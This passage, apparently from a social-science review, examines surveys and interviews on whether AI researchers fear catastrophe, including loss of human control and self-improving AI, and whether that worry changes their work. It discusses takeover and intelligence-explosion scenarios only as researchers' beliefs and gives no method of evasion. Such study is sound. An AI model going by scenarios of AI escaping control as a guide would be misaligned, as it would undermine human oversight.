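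The team's categories also separate some people who fear much the same thing. One answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" went under disempowerment (1.0%). Another, which said that AGI was approaching and nobody was ready, went under safety (1.6%). A further 2.0% of answers concerned superintelligent or sentient systems. Adding these three categories to existential risk and alignment gives

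$$3.4 + 4.0 + 1.0 + 1.6 + 2.0 = 12.0\%.$$

Because the team could give one answer up to three codes, the share of people with at least one of these five worries lies between 4% and 12%. At 12%, the combined group would be larger than any single worry in the table, but combining worries about how people use AI produces an even larger group. The team found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However the worries are grouped, at least twice as many researchers worried first about what people will do with AI as about AI escaping human control.

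Some of those people may fear a catastrophe too. Karanam notes that few of them described a particular misuse, so fears of an engineered plague and of scam emails could receive the same code. The 3% therefore covers only people whose main worry was AI itself destroying or overpowering humanity. The published categories don't show how many feared a disaster that people cause with AI.

Answers varied more with respondents' beliefs about AGI than with where they worked. Karanam reports that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and industry, but researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

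### Twenty-five researchers on automated AI research

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were research scientists who worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics ranging from doctoral students to professors, and five came from big technology firms, a start-up and non-profits.

The interviews were about AI systems that contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models. If such systems build better AI, which then builds even better AI, the result might be an *intelligence explosion*, in which progress speeds up until it no longer needs people. The interviewer asked people directly what risks they saw in this, whether it worried them more or less than other AI risks, and whether they had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI learns to improve itself faster than humans can follow.

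In 18 of the interviews, people said that automated research would make every other AI risk worse by bringing all the dangerous capabilities sooner. In 17, people feared that regulators and institutions would fall behind. Six people worried that whoever automated research first would gain lasting power over everyone else, and six worried that people would lose their jobs or become irrelevant. One professor expected this to happen to AI researchers.

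Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. At least 11 people must therefore have expressed such doubts and also put automated research among the most severe and urgent risks. These views can be consistent, since even a gradual speed-up could be too fast for regulators.

The figure of 20 in 25 comes from a ranking of AI risks, and the team did not ask how likely a catastrophe was. Someone who thought all AI risks were modest could still have ranked this one near the top.

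Field and colleagues found a clear divide between companies and universities. Every participant at a frontier company had thought about automated research and said colleagues discussed it regularly. Participant 6 said their company's leaders raised the worries themselves. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all, and another participant said academics who brought it up risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

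Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Several academics saw major obstacles, though one professor saw none to automating a doctoral student's work. One doctoral student argued that a model may produce plenty of ideas but that even experts can't recognise a field-changing one in advance. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had heard many such arguments over the years and watched them turn out false. The more sceptical participants pointed out that companies answer to investors and have reasons to exaggerate.

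People in both groups expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, because selling them would help competitors and use scarce computing power on customers. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Others thought that companies would have to release such models to satisfy investors, or that the government would step in. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for themselves. In the detailed results, only 20 people took a clear enough position to classify. Ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more complicated answers. The paper doesn't reconcile the two counts.

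Participants were split over *red lines*, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when crossed. One former company researcher compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Some participants thought that a precise limit, such as a test score, would stop matching the danger it stood for, and that a vague one would be impossible to enforce. Others feared that a limit would come too early and block useful work, or too late to help.

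Many sceptics preferred requiring companies to report on their progress and on the models they use internally. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency, but the team describes only five who clearly preferred it to fixed limits. These findings may be consistent, because a person can support both reporting rules and fixed limits.

### Why both can be right

O'Donovan and colleagues let people choose the subject, while Field and colleagues supplied it, which alone could produce a large difference in the results. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, more than three-quarters of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but they were responding to a statement that Field had written. The two teams also asked about different things, and a researcher can think a disaster possible, or even likely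 enough to deserve serious work, while worrying more about something else.

Out of 100 researchers, 40 would give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and 3 of those 40 would name it first when asked what worries them most.

| | At least a 10% chance of catastrophe | A lower chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names catastrophe first | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Names something else first | 37 | 60 | 97 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

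It would be true to report either that 97% of these researchers have other priorities or that 40% see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, because the 37 people in the lower left cell belong to both groups. The figures are only illustrative and come from different surveys. The 3% without other priorities comes from UCL, and the 40% is a round number towards the low end of the range in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI. In that survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

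Later results suggest that people like the 37 exist. AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results. Half the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. But when they rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 83% gave one of the two highest ratings to the spread of false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. This matches the UCL order of priorities, although UCL's team criticises AI Impacts for its focus on existential risk.

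Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a similar result from an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews. About 64% of 103 researchers thought it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, but most expected the main dangers to come from how people use AI. The poll is too small to support strong conclusions about the profession, but it makes it less likely that the two big studies differ only because Field's interviews took place 14 months later.

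#### Can someone believe in a 10% chance and worry more about something else?

Taken literally, a 10% chance that all eight billion people die is 800 million expected deaths, more than anything else on the UCL list could plausibly cause. The 37 may not measure worry by expected deaths. A researcher may think of deepfakes because she saw one that morning and her own work makes them easier to produce. She may also have thought the UCL question was about current AI.

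The 10% may also not be a firm belief. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents critics' argument that asking people directly about extinction shapes their answers. There is good evidence that wording matters. In a study that the AI Impacts team itself cites, college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave much lower figures.

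The 2023 survey contains a subtler example. The team asked some researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the second group gave higher answers, with a median of 10% against 5% and an average of 19.4% against 16.2%. The same thing happened in 2022. Mentioning a loss of control seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

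In response, AI Impacts points out that each question produced a median of 5% or 10%, that the medians barely changed between 2022 and 2023, and that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. In its *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the method. But every question mentioned extinction and none gave the odds of other disasters for comparison, so the similar medians don't rule out a larger wording effect common to all the questions.

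The UCL question was also biased, because it asked for "one thing" and so left out any worry that people held strongly but not most strongly. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that asking for probabilities hides the diversity of researchers' views, but asking for a single worry also hides some of what each researcher thinks.

It would be fairly easy to test how firm the 37 are. A team could ask the same people both questions in random order, then show half of them the odds of a few other disasters and ask again. If most people lowered their estimate from 10% to one in 10,000, the large figures would be weak evidence of fear. If the estimates held, it would be interesting to learn why so many people can believe the risk is that high without it becoming their main worry.

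#### Who agreed to answer

Field and colleagues looked for people who had thought about automated research. They searched for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and recruited at workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. They also looked for critics of the idea, so the sample isn't one-sided. But nearly everyone in it had a reason to think the subject was worth an hour of their time, unlike most of the researchers the UCL team invited.

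Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared people at a Harvard event with the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The organisers had adapted the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was about 50%, compared with 5% for the researchers, though changes to the wording and the time between the surveys probably explain some of the difference.

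Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published twelve video interviews with current and former staff of frontier companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented.

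The two research teams also had different sympathies. A training programme for AI safety researchers paid for the interviews, and David Krueger, one of the three authors, runs a non-profit that works on society-wide risks from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The UCL team thinks the safety field gives too much weight to speculative risks, and calls its 3% figure a corrective. Both teams were open about their opinions, and the results are probably honest answers to the questions asked, but each team chose a question that made the result it expected more likely.

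Neither study gives a good estimate of how many people fear catastrophe at frontier companies, where the answer matters most. Only 23% of the UCL respondents worked outside universities and research institutes, and the published results don't separate frontier staff from the rest. The eleven interviewees were chosen for their interest in one scenario, so they can't show how common the fear is among frontier staff. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts probably under-represents frontier staff too, because it finds respondents through conferences where their companies now publish less.

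### The certainty trough

The sociologist MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that doubt about a technology doesn't simply increase with distance from it. He had studied how accurate people believed ballistic missiles to be. The engineers and scientists who produced the accuracy figures knew how much judgement went into them. People one step away, such as officials who relied on the missiles but hadn't done the tests, were more certain. Outsiders who distrusted the whole programme, or supported a rival one, had the most doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the committed people in the middle form a dip, the *certainty trough*.

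If this holds for AI, the people who train and test models should be less sure of what the models can do than the executives, investors and politicians who talk about them. O'Donovan and colleagues predicted this, and concluded that their survey supported the idea that people are more enchanted by a technology when they are further from it.

Their data are a weak test of it, because the survey covers researchers and the team compared them with the British public, which leaves out the people in the middle. The comparison does fit one side of the trough, since 28% of the public thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. But the team concludes that researchers are uncertain mostly because their answers vary. Answers can vary without anyone being uncertain, since one person may be sure that AI will destroy jobs and another that it is all hype.

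Field and colleagues' interviews seem at first to count against the trough. The people nearest to the most capable models mostly worked at the companies, and they saw a clear path ahead, while the academics, a step further away, saw more obstacles.

Two explanations would reconcile this with the theory. Company researchers may have been confident about how AI would progress but unsure of the outcome. One who thought progress fairly predictable also compared self-improving AI to an event horizon, the edge of a black hole beyond which nobody can see. MacKenzie's engineers were similarly confident that their missiles would fly but less sure how close to the target they would land. Alternatively, company researchers may belong in the trough, since they depend on one firm's programme and may hear mainly about its successes. A professor who studies why models fail may be closer to the relevant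 knowledge, despite never having trained a large model.

This second defence is risky, because a theory can fit any result if its supporters decide afterwards who is "near". A fair test would decide beforehand how near each person is, based on their tasks, perhaps separating staff who run evaluations from managers who read summaries of them. Researchers would then ask for a range as well as a best guess. Someone who expects automated AI research between 2028 and 2030 is more certain than someone who says between 2028 and 2060, even if both are equally worried. Neither team collected such ranges.

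### What the counts do to the four explanations

If the UCL figure is roughly right, fewer practitioners fear catastrophe and build AI anyway than the headlines suggest. A computer vision researcher who worries mainly about surveillance doesn't have to reconcile her job with a belief in catastrophe, though her work may conflict to a lesser degree with her own worry. But the interviews suggest that practitioners who build AI despite fearing catastrophe are common in the places where this conflict matters most.

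The evidence is mixed on whether worry depends on knowing the arguments. Gates found that expecting AGI was nearly a prerequisite for concern, and the UCL split between people who did and didn't think it inevitable is consistent with that. But about 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named something other than existential risk or alignment. Their open answers don't show whether they hadn't heard the arguments or had put other concerns first. In the interviews, academics seemed to discuss the subject less. One company researcher said that academics feared losing funding if they talked about it, so those who kept quiet may still have known the arguments.

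The UCL survey provides the broadest support for the claim that developers place responsibility elsewhere. In nearly a quarter of the answers, respondents blamed the way people use AI rather than the people who build it. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for research and society for its uses. They were surprised, however, that two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Some of those respondents may have been thinking of companies rather than themselves. Field and colleagues' interviewees instead described a danger that a company could create by automating its own research, before any customer was involved, so they had no user to blame.

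The interviews are evidence against the simplest version of the view that companies limit worried staff, because frontier employees described being encouraged to talk about the danger. The participants who mentioned ridicule or lost funding were describing universities. Participants in only three of the 25 interviews cited commercial pressure to use automated research quickly as a reason for worry. But discussing a future scenario doesn't require a company to give anything up, as delaying a model would, and the interviewees who were current employees may have been reluctant to criticise their employers even anonymously. The UCL survey provides little evidence about employers, since most of its respondents worked in universities, though a majority of respondents thought the industry had too much influence on the direction of AI research.

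The expected secrecy matters most for the argument that it is responsible to work inside a frontier company. If companies keep their most capable models to themselves, only insiders will see what those models do, which makes careful insiders more valuable as researchers and as witnesses. Secrecy would also give a few companies more power, which some interviewees feared, and an insider's work would add to that power. The division over red lines also complicates the argument, since some participants doubted that anyone could enforce limits on rivals without intolerable surveillance.

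Many researchers may not need the inside argument, because they expect AI to be good on balance. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their view is closer to the hope Sun heard from frontier researchers than to Carlsmith's reluctant reasoning. Nanda's reason is closer to Carlsmith's, since he told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

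## Does worry change daily work?

Nanda's reason for staying at Google DeepMind depends on what he does there, which an interview can't show. To tell whether worry changes what someone does, a researcher has to compare the person's fears with their working week and also know what they would have done without the fear, which most studies leave out.

Leaving it out can be misleading. Suppose engineers at one company rate their worry at eight out of ten and spend two hours a week on reducing risks. At another company, engineers rate theirs at three and also spend two hours. The first group has the larger belief-practice gap, and its extra worry seems to have produced nothing. At a third company, engineers rate their worry at eight and spend twelve hours, because the company requires twelve hours of everyone. Their gap looks small, but worry has made no difference there either. The quantity that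 answers the question is

$$\text{effect of worry} = \text{hours this person spends} - \text{hours the same person would spend unworried},$$

and nobody can observe both terms at once. Asking people before and after something changes their minds comes closest. Gates's follow-up emails did roughly that, though they didn't ask what people's new actions at work were.

### A gap among convinced people

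What people believe and what they do at work can differ even without fear or a profit-seeking employer. For *Studying People to Study AI*, a team based mainly in Toronto asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about methods that involve people, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. Respondents rated how often they used each kind of method and how useful it would be to them. The team subtracted the first rating from the second and found a positive gap in every discipline and for every kind of method.

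Subtracting how often people use a method from how useful they find it is a little odd. Someone who rates interviews as very useful but seldom does any gets a large gap, even if she thinks a sociologist should do them. The gap measures a failure to act on belief only if everyone who finds a method useful ought to use it.

Respondents also rated how much various obstacles held them back, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (a great deal). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, trouble finding participants 1.8, and damage to their careers 0.9. Of the 17 people the team interviewed, one lost a grant and had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared about benchmarks planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" and keep the thesis looking like ordinary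 AI research.

About 71% of the respondents worked at universities, where they had no product launch to rush for, but their obstacles still resemble those of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed. However, people also cite "lack of time" when they prefer to do something else, and survey answers don't show which reason applies.

### Developers asked about harm

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020), in *This is Just a Prototype*, interviewed eight people on three Finnish health-care projects to learn what developers do about ethics when nobody requires anything of them. The projects were building a tool to detect social marginalisation, a speech-based aid for diagnosing memory illness, and an indoor navigation system. The researchers chose health care because they expected people there to think about ethics more than developers elsewhere do. They call the projects startup-like because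 the teams were short of time and money and were building prototypes, which real customers tested.

The researchers listed each person's concerns and looked for actions that addressed them. Developers worried about errors in their code and could describe how they prevented them, but ethical concerns mostly had no matching action. One developer of the diagnostic aid said the team had talked about the risks of systems that support decisions, "but it doesn't really affect what we do". A developer on the navigation project said, "It is just a prototype". People tended to count only physical injury as harm. An analyst on the marginalisation tool could imagine it misdirecting a region's funds, but added that nobody would die as a result.

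Vakkuri and colleagues also report that the developers seemed to notice the possible harms only when the interviewer asked about them. Some of these developers may not have been worried before the interview, in which case they couldn't have acted on the concern earlier. The researcher would still record a concern with no matching action, which looks like a gap between belief and practice. A second visit a few months later would have shown whether the new concern led to any action.

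Vakkuri and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of practical methods, and recommend that researchers develop some. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), an earlier and shorter report on the same eight interviews, says more bluntly that the concerns went unaddressed "for business reasons", since nobody had made ethics a formal requirement. The one partial exception was the team on the marginalisation tool, which could explain how its algorithm reached its results. The 2019 report says the team pursued this because the project required it. The other two teams relied on ready-made components that they didn't fully understand. A developer of the diagnostic aid thought transparency was important, but the managers set aside no time for it.

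The requirement may not have been the cause, because there were only three projects and the marginalisation team also had more mathematical skill than the others. The developers' most common defence was partly true, because a prototype does less damage than a finished product. But developers also decide how a system will learn at the prototype stage, and that decision is hard to undo later.

### When a regulator asks

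Some people who build medical AI have to deal with harm as part of their job. *AI and the iterable epistopics of risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024) draws on about five hours of online conversations, held without prepared questions, with three employees of a medical device manufacturer, a security expert who worked on machine learning in vehicles, and a policy expert who had worked for Britain's regulator of medical devices. The phrase "iterable epistopics" comes from the sociologist Mike Lynch and refers to matters that people know how to recognise and handle in their own work, such as measurement in a laboratory, and that researchers can then study in other settings.

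The manufacturer's director of research described a system that sorted medical images and could answer "I don't know". It sorted about 90% of images without mistakes and passed the rest to the customer's staff. Some customers disliked having to look at one image in ten. If the software handled those too, it would misclassify about one in 100 images overall. A clinic with 10,000 images would therefore have to either check 1,000 of them or accept about 100 errors. The firm's data scientist added that for a slowly progressing disease, a missed case may be less serious than a false alarm because the patient will come back. These people routinely weighed harms to patients, and nobody in the conversation described this as worry.

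Regulators set much of the routine. America's Food and Drug Administration let a small company sell its image software only for the one camera model on which the company had tested it. At the manufacturer, the regulatory department asks whether any proposed change alters what the device is for. If it does, the firm may need a new clinical trial, which can take up to a year and a half, so everyone has a reason to hope the answer is no. The question also makes everyone consider risk at a fixed point in development. The ethics staff studied by Ali and colleagues had no such fixed point.

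People formally responsible for a risk may not understand it. The security expert had looked at a braking system with roughly 20 sensors, each using machine learning, but the safety engineers who had to sign for the vehicle told him that it contained no machine learning. The expert saw the danger and was responsible for dealing with it. He thought an engineer should be able to explain the decision in court, but for large connected systems he admitted, "I honestly don't know how to do that".

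All this evidence still comes from what people told researchers. The manufacturer made the researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement and approved their account before they used it. Many other partners in the same research project refused to go on the record, and the people who did talk may have had more careful habits than those who refused.

The Finnish developers and the device maker worked in the same industry, and neither study measured how worried anyone was. Still, comparing the studies suggests that much careful work happens whether or not anyone is afraid, because a regulator or a court will ask about it.

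### How a concern gets lost

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) argues that people work out what a principle requires while they deal with particular data, users and tools. Do-Ngoc and Carmel think "gap" is the wrong word because it suggests that principles are complete from the start and that practice falls short because people don't know enough or companies don't enforce enough. They interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI for use against human trafficking. Nearly everyone in that field wants to stop exploitation, so the familiar claim that companies care only about profit explains less of what happens there.

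The same principle led two of the 14 to opposite practices. One worked on a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation, and assumed that an abuser might be reading over the user's shoulder. So the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect network addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. The other gathered intelligence from the dark web and protected the data once it was collected, but held that there is "no right to privacy" where people are being exploited. An auditor with a checklist would find that the second person fell short on privacy, though that person would say that finding victims came first.

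Do-Ngoc and Carmel trace four steps. Someone has to perceive a concern, judge that it is important, act on it, and get the result built into a system or a procedure. A concern can disappear at any step. Their examples resemble the four explanations of why worried people keep building, though they don't make that comparison themselves:

| How the concern disappears | Example from the interviews | Explanation it resembles |
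|---|---|---|
| Nobody perceives it | An investigator had almost nothing to say when asked about racial profiling | People don't know the arguments |
| Someone judges that another aim outweighs it | The dark-web specialist put detection ahead of privacy | The good of the work exceeds the harm |
| Someone hands it to others | A developer said that whoever applies a technology must question its ethics | Responsibility lies elsewhere |
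| Someone lacks the means to act | A researcher wanted to spend time with the people a tool would affect, but the fellowship didn't pay for it | Organisations limit what people can do |
| Nobody maintains what it produced | Tools lapsed after staff left | Organisations limit what people can do |

Fourteen people in one small field supplied examples of all four, so any one explanation is unlikely to cover a whole profession. A single figure for "the gap" would also combine failures that have different remedies. Training might help the investigator, but it would not help the researcher on the fellowship.

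Some of the best evidence that worry changes work can't be seen from outside. A team making a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Front-line staff wanted the photographs, but the team left them out because it decided they could endanger workers. Do-Ngoc and Carmel point out that reviews of finished systems miss whatever developers chose not to collect, link or infer. Such reviews would also miss an experiment that a frontier researcher decided against because it frightened her.

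Do-Ngoc and Carmel's argument doesn't quite get rid of the gap between principles and practice. If practice settles what a principle requires, then the dark-web specialist's idea of privacy is as good as the chatbot maker's, and neither can fall short. But the paper describes concerns being lost or weakened, which assumes some standard by which they should have survived. In effect, Do-Ngoc and Carmel keep the gap and divide it into stages, which makes it easier to study. They also relied on what people told them, although anyone could open the chatbot and look for the exit button.

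### The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier"

Signing a public letter is an act that outsiders can check. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter on slowing AI development. A plain-text copy of the letter's public list shows that 1,134 people had signed by 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026).

| Employer | Signatories by 28 July | Share |
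|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Google and Meta employ far more people than Anthropic, so the difference in the share of staff who signed must be greater than the table shows. Many signatories build models, but the list also includes a recruiter, an account executive and a network engineer.

Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) withheld their names. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed under his own name, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so employees at those companies were hardly defying their leaders by signing. Some of them still chose to be anonymous. The list doesn't give their reasons, which could include worries about future employers, reporters or strangers online. Senior support also makes a named signature weaker evidence of private worry, because some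 people may sign what their boss has signed.

Seventy of the signatories left comments, and more than half of them either called for coordination between companies or countries or complained about the race between them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody is willing to stop alone. Swante Scholz, a Google employee, worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". A few people signed with reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that a badly run slowdown could do more harm than good and wanted someone to plan it properly. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, feared that many proposals for a pause would leave too few people in control of AI.

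None of the 70 commenters mentions refusing, delaying or changing a task because of the danger. Admitting to this beside an employer's name would be unwise, and nobody had asked them about it. Those who do describe their daily work mostly describe it speeding up. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote his own code a year earlier, but now he gives Claude instructions and lets it run the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining there, wrote that models do more of the work every month and that this had greatly sped up progress. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every future he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.

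The letter is therefore good evidence that worried staff will act together when doing so requires little sacrifice and a colleague or manager has already done it, but not that they work differently afterwards. Coxon and Hubinger both signed, and six weeks later one had resigned and the other was still in his job.

The letter could still affect what companies do. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped that coordination would become possible once people at the various companies, in America and China, saw that all the others also wanted to slow down. The same reasoning applies to the two racing companies, each of which slows down only if it thinks its rival probably will. A thousand signatures might make each company think its rival is more likely to slow down. Worry would then change daily work indirectly, by changing what companies expect of one another and, as a result, what they ask of their staff.

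### What fieldwork has covered

Ahmed and colleagues' ethnography of the AI safety community comes close to studying the people this question concerns. It covers the community's career advice, research papers, forums, forecasting and prize competitions. The researchers asked how people who share ideas about existential risk became a community that produces knowledge and influences companies and governments. Money was part of the answer, and in 2022 a fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for many of the community's projects until the exchange went bankrupt.

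Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, joins the forums, and decides to devote her career to the risks of AI. She takes a job building large language models, and in her spare time she reads papers about making them safer. We need to compare the beliefs and work of people like her, but Ahmed and colleagues only studied settings outside workplaces like hers. Finding out whether such reading affects the models people build would take someone who works alongside them.

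No published study appears to be based on long participant observation inside a frontier AI company. Companies have reason to refuse, since an observer would see unreleased models and hear about plans useful to competitors. Another difficulty, according to people interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI*, is that companies and non-profits often lack the ethics boards that approve research on people at universities.

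Researchers can sometimes study secretive workplaces through fieldwork. In the late 1980s the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson went to live in Livermore, California, where Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designed nuclear weapons. He had campaigned against such weapons, and because he had no security clearance, he never watched anyone design one. He got to know the scientists in town, at their churches and clubs, and in the parts of the laboratory open to visitors, and he interviewed many of them at length. He published the results as *Nuclear Rites* in 1996.

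Gusterson found political liberals and regular churchgoers among the nuclear weapons designers, and many had considered the ethics of the job. Most believed that a conscientious person could design nuclear weapons because the weapons prevented war by making it too terrible to start. This is close to the argument that it is responsible to work inside a frontier AI company. In both cases, people accept a dangerous technology in order to make the worst outcome less likely.

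Interviews alone could have collected that argument, but living among the scientists also let Gusterson see how the laboratory helped make it convincing. New recruits arrived with varied opinions and gradually learned the laboratory's way of answering the ethical question. The long security investigation and the rules about what staff could say at home set them apart from everyone else. Gusterson compared nuclear tests to rituals. Taking part in one gave designers standing among their colleagues, and a weapon that exploded as predicted reassured them that people could control such weapons.

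If Gusterson was right, the work affected how much the scientists worried at least as much as the reverse. The same could happen at a frontier company, where someone who has watched twenty models pass their safety tests may feel calmer about the next one, regardless of what the tests can detect. She may then explain her calm with an argument she already knew, and a later interview would record only the argument. An anthropologist's expectation of finding rituals may have biased Gusterson's interpretation, and he couldn't know what the same people would have believed had they worked elsewhere. Still, his fieldwork suggests that researchers should interview recruits before they start work.

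### A study that could separate the four explanations

A better study would track concerns instead of people. Observers would spend a year with several teams at a frontier company, including both capabilities and safety teams. Whenever someone raised a possible harm unprompted, in a meeting, a message or a design document, the observer would record who it was, what it would take to address the harm and what had happened three months later. For teams without an observer, researchers could use the company's own records. Even the small Finnish projects had documents and version histories that showed who had decided what. Such records would also include some experiments that people proposed and then dropped, which can't be seen in a finished model.

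The researchers would interview everyone once at the start, and new recruits before they began work. They would ask an open question about what worries people before asking about extinction. They would then not bring up risk again until the end of the year, because asking about harms can create concerns that a study then finds nobody acted on.

Observation alone wouldn't be enough, because most of the explanations can account for concern that doesn't change what people do. So the company would also change three things in randomly chosen teams. Some teams would spend an afternoon on the arguments about catastrophic risk with a skilled sceptic and a skilled advocate, while the others spent an afternoon on something unrelated. In some teams, one member would become answerable by name for a particular risk. Some teams would get the right to hold back a release or a training run for a week without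 asking anyone. Responsibility and power usually come together in ordinary jobs, so some teams should get only one of these last two changes, some both and some neither.

Whether rivals slow down is beyond any researcher's control. The observers could, however, ask people beforehand what they would do if a rival verifiably paused, and be present if one did. The four explanations predict different results:

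| Change | Worry depends on the arguments | Responsibility lies elsewhere | Companies limit staff | Working inside is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team hears the arguments | Staff raise more concerns and act on more | Staff raise more and pass them on | Staff raise more, but few lead anywhere | Little change among people who already knew them |
| One person becomes answerable | Little change | That person acts on more | Little change unless the team can also delay | Little change |
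| The team may delay for a week | Little change | Little change | Worried staff use the right early | Staff use it only where a week would reduce the risk |
| A rival verifiably pauses | Little change | Little change | Managers relax deadlines, and staff then do more | Worried staff press for a pause, even if managers don't |

Two explanations predict a change in the last row, and who changes first would distinguish them. If companies are holding people back, managers should change first. If people keep building because their rivals do, the first to ask for a slower pace should be the staff who used to defend the current one.

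The study would have to be large. Suppose that teams normally act on 20% of the concerns they raise, and that the right to delay would raise this to 35%. The number of concerns needed in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference is about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.275 \times 0.725}{0.15^2} \approx 142,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two shares and $\delta$ the difference between them. Concerns from the same team tend to meet the same fate, because they go to the same manager. If each team raises ten in a year and their outcomes are modestly correlated (0.1), the requirement nearly doubles, to about 270 concerns or 27 teams in each group. One observer can't follow 54 teams, which is why the company's records are as important as the fieldwork.

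The share of concerns a team acts on can also mislead. A team that hears the arguments may raise 30 concerns instead of 10 and act on 6 instead of 2. It is acting on three times as many concerns, but the share is still 20%, so the researchers should report the counts too.

Few companies would let junior staff stop a training run for a social science study. A company could start with lower-stakes work, such as an internal tool, or researchers could look for a reorganisation that happened to give one team the right to delay work and not another. Even in a small study, if people who put the chance of catastrophe above 10% get this right and never use it, company limits can't be the main reason they carry on. They might still believe that a week's delay would only help a rival. Observers could check this by comparing what they did when a rival had paused with what they did when none had.
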